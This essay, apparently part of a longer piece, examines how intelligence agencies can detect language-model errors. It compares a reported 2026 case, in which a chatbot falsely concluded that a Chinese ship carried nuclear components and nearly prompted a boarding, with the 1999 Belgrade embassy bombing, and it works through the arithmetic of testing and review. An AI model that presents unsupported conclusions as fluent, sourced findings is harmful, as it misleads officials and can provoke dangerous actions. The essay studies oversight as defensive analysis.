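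The experiment provides little evidence about fluency, because the advice was only an identification, friend or enemy, with no prose around it. Participants could also check the advice against a guide showing the features of each side's planes, while an analyst who asks a chatbot what a ship is carrying usually has no such guide.

In a simulated flight task published in 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues found that people with a very reliable automated aid made errors of omission. They missed events the aid failed to flag, and people without the aid did better at noticing them. In intelligence work, a model that summarises 200 reports and leaves out the important one produces this kind of error. Every sentence in the summary may be accurate, so a reviewer who reads only the summary would find nothing wrong.

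Better models may make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who never see a tool fail have little reason to keep checking it, so each rare error is more likely to get through. The better tool also makes fewer errors, so this doesn't make it worse overall. But an agency can't measure its reviewers' vigilance with one model and assume it will stay the same with the next.

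Asking a model to explain its answer may not help users detect its errors. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or take a lot of effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make users check the answer for themselves work better.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that a model's error had got through a real intelligence system (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to four unnamed people familiar with the episode, a report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

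The report began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the Chinese ship's cargo manifest (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and falsely concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related.

The analyst didn't notice the flaw, used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it on. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

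Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and halted the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. One source told CNN the report was "entirely false" and that the episode "almost started a war".

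Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive identifies the officials who caught the error or explains why they rechecked it. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was actually carrying. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

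Within days, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general, the government's internal investigators, unrestricted access to examine this case and others, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). IANS notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failures.

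Without an official investigation, the public can't tell whether the chatbot invented the cargo or misread an ambiguous entry that might also have fooled a person. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military had no common rules for catching them. This suggests that the error about the ship was not isolated, but the sources gave neither the number of errors nor the number of AI-assisted reports, so an error rate can't be calculated from their account.

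### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured about twenty people. The CIA had picked the building, believing it was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency.

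George Tenet, then CIA director, explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July. The agency had the correct street address of the arms directorate but not its position. An intelligence officer estimated the position from three maps by comparing house numbers on nearby streets, a method soldiers learn for finding rough locations. Two of the maps were commercial, from 1989 and 1996, and the third was a US government map from 1997. None showed the directorate's headquarters or the embassy's current site. The officer's estimate was about 300 metres off, at the site of the embassy.

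Tenet said the method was wholly unsuitable for aiming bombs. But once the estimate was on a target sheet as coordinates, it looked as exact as the coordinates of any other target.

The reviews that followed should have caught the error. Military and intelligence databases listed the embassy at its old address in another part of the city, although it had moved in 1996 and American diplomats had visited the new building. Satellite pictures of the new building showed no flag or sign. Thomas Pickering, the American diplomat who went to Beijing to explain the bombing, said the US command in Europe had checked the coordinates against a database entry containing the same information. He called this circular, because it could not have uncovered the original error.

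One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms directorate and telephoned colleagues in Europe to say so, but the mission went ahead. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. The account above comes from the American government. The Chinese government rejected the American explanation, and some European newspapers later reported that the strike had been deliberate, which the United States denied.

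### Where the checks failed

| | Chinese ship, 2026 | Belgrade embassy, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | a chatbot's conclusion about the cargo | an officer's estimate of a building's position |
| What made it look sound | the standard report format | exact coordinates on a target sheet |
| Checks that missed it | the analyst's reading of the answer; commanders' first reading of the report | databases with the wrong embassy address; a comparison of the coordinates with themselves |
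| Check that caught it | officials went back to the underlying intelligence | none before the strike |

In both cases a polished product hid a weak method, so the problem is older than language models. Reviewers saw a finished item in the usual form, a set of coordinates in 1999 and fluent prose in 2026, and assumed that somebody had done the work that form implies.

The weakness of the method was easier to discover in the 1999 case than in the 2026 one. The officer in 1999 knew that he had estimated the position from house numbers and could have told anyone who asked. The analyst in 2026 probably couldn't have explained how the chatbot got from a cargo list to a nuclear weapons programme, so a sceptical colleague would have had to go back to the sources.

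The second use of AI, to format the report, may have removed another safeguard. Analysts who write up their own findings have to decide which source supports each sentence, and they sometimes discover that none does. A model can write the same sentence without anyone checking whether a source supports it.

Two cases can't show that model errors are easier to detect, even though people caught the model's error in time and missed the human one. Officials may have taken a second look because boarding a Chinese ship in wartime is a drastic step. They might not have caught a false claim about the same cargo in a background paper. The public also hears mainly about errors that end in a disaster or a near miss, so any comparison of famous cases leaves out the ordinary errors that people and models make.

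AI also does not remove the kind of error that led to the Belgrade bombing. The senators' letter cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an article in The Decoder, reports that AI-assisted targeting missed a note identifying one target as a school. In the article, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the Pentagon's first large AI project, says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He adds that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. If so, the military was adding faster tools while it had fewer people able to check them.

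### What an agency can test

Defenders of the human baseline reply that human errors can stay hidden for a long time. The wrong address of the Chinese embassy sat in American databases for about three years, and nobody noticed until bombs hit the embassy. The false assumptions behind the 2002 Iraq estimate went uncorrected until inspectors could search the country. Machines can also be right when people overrule them. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board.

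How quickly an error surfaces depends heavily on the kind of judgment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet that its crew had mistaken for an anti-ship missile. A radio call came through, "Stop shooting at us", and a full Navy investigation followed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). No similar alert follows when an analyst or a language model misjudges a foreign leader's intentions.

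The advantage of a model is that an agency doesn't have to wait for events to expose its mistakes. It could give a model the manifests of 3,000 ships whose cargo inspectors later confirmed and count the wrong answers. Even a perfect score would leave some uncertainty. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives roughly

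$$p = \frac{3}{n},$$

so 3,000 cases without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.1%. An analyst who reads 50 manifests a year without a mistake has shown only that his or her error rate is below 6%.

An agency can also try to reproduce a model's mistake. Investigators who had the analyst's original question could put it to the chatbot a hundred times. If the nuclear cargo appeared in three answers, the analyst was unlucky, and asking twice would probably have exposed the error. If it appeared in 97, asking again would probably not have helped. They could then remove the signals intelligence, or change one line of the manifest, and see when the wrong answer disappeared. The CIA could not do this with the officer who misplaced the arms directorate, because he already knew the outcome.

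Logs make such a replay possible. The *Studies in Intelligence* article recommends that analysts mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts they used, and that agencies keep audit logs and review cases where AI led to a mistaken judgment. A log could also show which other reports relied on the same tool and the same kind of data, so that finding one error would help reviewers find others. The US military seems far from having such a system. Schuler cites CNN's finding that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

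Reviewers need testing, as models do. An agency could plant 40 false statements in a batch of drafts without telling the reviewers. If they find 28, their catch rate is 70%. Suppose they also find 14 errors that nobody planted. At the same catch rate, the drafts originally contained about $14 / 0.7 = 20$ such errors, and about 6 remain. Running the exercise separately on analysts' and models' drafts would show whether models' errors are harder to detect. The method works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Planting a believable error in good prose takes skill, though a model might be good at it.

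### What testing cannot reveal

A test needs correct answers to mark against, and an agency has the fewest for the questions where it most needs them. It can test on thousands of cargo lists with known outcomes, but not on weapons programmes that a government has successfully hidden, because the agency doesn't know they exist.

The 3,000 clean cases are also evidence only about similar cases. A model that reads peacetime manifests perfectly may do worse in a war, when shippers relabel cargo, crews switch off their transponders, and an adversary has a reason to plant false documents. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, an organisation that checks 2,000 manifests a week can expect two wrong answers a week, and a test of a few hundred cases would probably have found no errors.

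Testing a model on its own leaves out the people who use it. The chatbot's wrong answer would have been harmless if the analyst had checked it against the manifest. Analysts may check carefully during a trial, when they know someone is watching, and less carefully after the tool has always seemed right for six months.

A log records a model's input and output, but not why one led to the other. Investigators can ask the model to explain its answer, but the explanation may be as fluent and as wrong as the answer itself. Changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes is slower and more trustworthy, but it shows only which inputs mattered in that case.

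People also write the answers that models are tested against, so human errors can hide a model's errors. If an American agency had tested a model on the locations of embassies in Belgrade in 1998, it would have checked the answers against its own databases, which still listed the Chinese embassy's old address. It would have marked that address correct, and marked a model wrong for giving the new address from a local phone book.

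## Weighing error rate, detection and cost together

Officials who read finished intelligence see only the errors that remain after review. How many remain depends on how often the writer errs and how often reviewers notice. The uncaught error rate combines the two:

$$\text{uncaught error rate} = \text{error rate} \times \text{share of errors that review misses}$$

### Errors that get past review

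In an invented case, analysts err in 10 of every 100 reports, and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. A model errs in 5 of every 100, but reviewers catch only 10% of its errors because they look so much like correct statements.

| Drafts by | Reports with an error | Share that reviewers catch | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| analysts | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| a model | 5 | 10% | 4.5 |

The model makes half as many errors as the analysts, yet slightly more of them reach the reader. Reviewers would have to catch 1 of its 5 errors, or 20%, for the two methods to break even. For any model,

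$$\text{break-even catch rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{analysts' uncaught error rate}}{\text{model's error rate}}.$$

For the model to match the analysts, reviewers would have to catch half of its errors if it erred in 8 reports, and none if it erred in 4. The objection that model errors are hard to detect therefore becomes weaker as models make fewer errors.

An agency would need a fairly large test to tell a 10% catch rate from a 20% one. If it planted 40 errors in a model's drafts and reviewers found 4, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 3% to 24%. With 100 planted errors and 10 found, the interval would run from about 5% to 18% and exclude the break-even rate.

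Such tests are rare. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI in investigations that rely on public sources, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in that field. In the only directly relevant study it cites, ten expert reviewers accepted faked cyber threat reports as often as real ones.

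The rate per report also doesn't account for how many reports an office publishes. If a model makes drafting cheap enough that an office publishes 300 reports instead of 100, the number of uncaught errors rises from 4.5 to 13.5. Because models tend to make the same errors, several desks may also publish the same one.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Some uncaught errors do more harm than others. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a badly calibrated probability, a late warning and a losing trade, whose harms can't be compared by the size of the error alone. To estimate the total harm, an agency can multiply the number of uncaught errors of each type by the harm one such error does, then add the results.

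Suppose analysts and a model each judge 1,000 times whether one country is about to attack another, and these errors remain after review. The figures are again invented.

| Judgments by | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total errors | Total cost if a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| analysts | 2 | 40 | 42 | 240 |
| a model | 4 | 15 | 19 | 415 |

The model makes fewer than half as many errors as the human analysts but does far more harm overall. The two would do equal harm if a miss were 12.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

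In a routine summary, such as a digest of a foreign country's newspapers, a miss probably does about as much harm as a false alarm. Leaving out a minor speech and including an irrelevant one each waste a little of the reader's time, and a reader who doubts a sentence can open the original article. An agency can then compare total errors, and there is a good case for using a model that makes fewer than its analysts. In a warning of war, a miss may do thousands of times as much harm as a false alarm, and nobody can look up the right answer. But a routine summary may also need to include signs of war. If one newspaper mentions that hospitals near the border are calling in blood donors, a digest that omits it has missed a possible warning.

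The high cost of a missed attack also lowers the probability at which an alarm is worthwhile. With the costs in the table and a probability of attack $p$, silence costs $100p$ on average and an alarm costs $1-p$. The alarm has the lower average cost whenever $p$ is above 1/101, or about 1%. A model that raises alarms only above 50% would stay silent about an attack it rated at 20%, however good its probabilities were.

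Lowering that threshold might change the model's record from 4 misses and 15 false alarms to 2 misses and 30 false alarms. Its errors would then cost 230, slightly less than the analysts'. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, count this adjustability as an advantage of machines, because it is hard to train people towards a particular mix of errors and they may apply it inconsistently. A fair test would therefore set the model's threshold to suit the costs of each kind of error before comparing the model with analysts.

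Agreeing on how much harm each kind of error does may be harder than measuring the errors, because false alarms can be very harmful too. The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can* notes that the mistaken judgment about Iraq's weapons helped to justify the 2003 invasion. That false positive did more harm than most misses. Frequent false alarms also lead officials to ignore later warnings, so the harm from each one depends on how many came before it.

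### When people work with a model

Experiments that pair people with AI come closest to testing the CIA's planned "coworkers". Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons of people doing a task with and without generative AI, drawn from 420 published papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it.

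Only 171 of the comparisons also included AI working alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Part of this deficit may be due to chance, since the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by luck. Leaving out 8 outliers among the 54 experiments reduced the deficit to 0.20. The results varied widely between experiments. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

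*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports results from their 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older types of AI. The combination of person and AI beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but trailed it by 0.54 when the AI was better. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the same meta-analysis found losses on decisions and gains on creating content, so a model may help an analyst more with drafting a summary than with deciding whether to issue a warning. As models overtake people at a task, adding a person also becomes more likely to lower accuracy.

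A person improves on a model only by recognising when it is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions about mammograms. It also cites research in which people gave correct AI advice too little weight.

In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) studied stock analysts, who gather information about companies and forecast their earnings. They compared American analysts' reports that cited the data company FactSet with reports that did not, before and after FactSet added a generative AI tool to its platform in December 2023. After the change, the FactSet reports used 26% more sources and appeared sooner after earnings announcements, but the accuracy of their forecasts fell by 0.157 standard deviations relative to the other reports.

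The fall in accuracy was concentrated among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. A machine-learning program that used the information in the reports, along with company data, did not become less accurate. Xue and colleagues infer that the new information was sound and that busy analysts lacked the attention to sort it. The cause is uncertain because the researchers could see only which reports cited FactSet, not who had used the AI tool, and because analysts chose their own platforms. If the explanation is right, a model could make an overworked intelligence analyst's report look better researched while making the analyst's judgments worse.

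How people use the model also seems to matter. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, asked people in Berkeley to forecast live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Some worked without AI and others with one of four language models. Ming then sorted the people who had worked with a model by how they had used it.

| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score |
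|---|---|---|
| people without a model | 35 | 0.147 |
| people who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| people who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| people who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| the models alone, on average | none | 0.055 |

The 42 people with a model averaged about 0.136, barely better than the people without one and much worse than the models alone. Those who used it to check a guess scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Ming thinks they used the model to confirm what they already believed, and calls this the classic "human-in-the-loop". The nine who reasoned with the model scored better than any of the four models alone. They were also more curious and intellectually humble than the others, so telling every analyst to work this way might not produce the same results. Each of these groups had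 only nine people, so the study supports running a larger trial but is not enough to base a policy on.

### Combining separate judgments

An agency can also collect the analyst's and the model's judgments separately and combine them by a fixed rule. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), AI alone was right on 65.3% of 3,957 test items, and committees of people working without AI were right on a further 12.7%. A perfect method of choosing between them would have been right on 78.0%. None of the methods tested reliably came close, and people who worked with AI assistance corrected fewer of the model's errors.

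A model can be worth consulting even if it is less accurate than the forecast an agency already has. Call the existing forecast $g$, the model's forecast $f$ and the outcome $y$ (1 or 0). The agency can move part of the way, $\lambda$, towards the model:

$$\text{combined forecast} = g + \lambda(f - g).$$

With $g = 30\%$, $f = 60\%$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the combined forecast is 36%. The share that minimises the Brier score is

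$$\lambda = -\frac{\text{average of } (f-g)(g-y)}{\text{average of } (f-g)^2}.$$

It is positive when the model's disagreements tend to point towards the truth, and zero when they are unrelated to the existing forecast's errors. An agency can estimate it only from questions with known outcomes.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested whether language models could improve existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods. They used 4,974 past questions and four open models that could not search for news. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, yet adding the models reduced the error by 3.35%, from about 0.076 to 0.073. The benefit roughly halved when the models saw the existing forecast first. The models contributed more on questions that few people had forecast, which is encouraging for intelligence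 questions that only two or three analysts follow.

Berger and colleagues examined a rule for yes-or-no decisions. A person and a machine decide separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, with independent errors. The rule gives the right answer in three situations:

- The first person and the machine are both right ($0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$).
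- The first person is right, the machine is wrong and the second person is right ($0.7 \times 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.098$).
- The first person is wrong, the machine is right and the second person is right ($0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.168$).

The rule is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. It also needs an average of only 1.4 people per decision, against 2.4 for the vote if the third person steps in only to break ties. But if the machine is right 90% of the time, the rule reaches only 86.8%, so the machine would be more accurate alone.

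Berger and colleagues found the same pattern in six sets of real decisions, including two on geopolitical forecasting. The rule beat three-person votes by 2 to 10 percentage points, and the machine alone beat the rule every time. Only one of the six machines was a language model.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) also found no gain from combining human and model predictions in a contest to predict which new ventures would do best. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, and averaging in the best person's predictions lowered the correlation to 0.67. Simple averaging with a person doesn't help when the model is far ahead, though Tiwari and colleagues' method could give that person a very small weight.

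An agency can make disagreements more useful by choosing a model whose confidence helps separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence did this. The better an adviser's confidence separated right from wrong answers, the more a person working with it outperformed whichever of the two was better alone.

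The uncaught-error calculation also applies to these arrangements. Suppose analysts who draft with the model in the first example make errors in 6 of 100 reports. If reviewers catch 40% of those errors, 3.6 get through, fewer than when the analysts or the model work alone. If reviewers catch only 10% because the drafts are as hard to check as the model's own, 5.4 get through, more than when either works alone.

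### Who answers for a model's error

Martin describes intelligence as delegation, in which officials hand the work of making sense of the world to an intelligence service. An analyst who asks a model what a set of reports means delegates that work in turn to the model. Officials can still summon the analyst and ask for reasons, but the analyst may not know how the model reached its answer.

Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, says people take on the risk when AI speeds up the agency's work, as quoted in GovCIO's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*. According to *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows*, analysts keep responsibility for final judgments, but how this will work is unclear. Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) proposes updating Directive 203 to clarify who is responsible for the analysis.

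Some people think accountability matters only for its effect on errors. Analysts who must defend a judgment take more care over it, and an agency that can trace a mistake can prevent the next one. If giving the work to a model weakens either effect, the loss will show up as more uncaught errors or more harmful ones, so also holding models to a stricter standard would count the same harm twice. A stricter standard could also lead to deaths, because an agency that waits for a model to be twice as good as its analysts will miss attacks that a slightly better model at the same cost would have caught. The officials who approve a model can answer for its mistakes, as they do for a faulty satellite.

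Others think accountability matters even when the error rates are equal. People harmed by a wrong judgment, and the public in whose name the government acted, have a claim to an explanation from someone who weighed the evidence and can face consequences for getting it wrong. The CIA could punish the officers behind the Belgrade bombing, but it could not punish a model. Punishing an analyst who signed a model's judgment without a real chance to find the flaw would be unfair and would not give anyone that explanation. Berger and colleagues note that people prefer human agency in decisions with serious ethical consequences, and that laws such as the European AI Act treat accountability as essential.

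The two views lead to different choices if a model lets 2 errors per 100 reports through and analysts let through 4, with every drawback, including any loss of care, already counted. On the first view, the agency should use the model. Someone who holds the second view may still prefer the analysts for judgments that could get people killed, but then has to say how many extra errors they would accept. Human control can add errors, as it did in all six of Berger and colleagues' datasets, where a rule under which a person approved every decision was less accurate than the machine alone.

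Accountability may be a separate reason for caution, but it is a weak reason to demand a lower error rate, because a more accurate model is no easier to question. It is a better reason to require a named person who has read the sources and can defend the judgment without referring to the model. For a digest of newspapers, that might take a few minutes. For a warning of war, the person would have to repeat much of the analysis, and the agency would lose much of the time it hoped to save. Without that work, naming someone is a formality, and the false report about the Chinese ship also had an analyst behind it.
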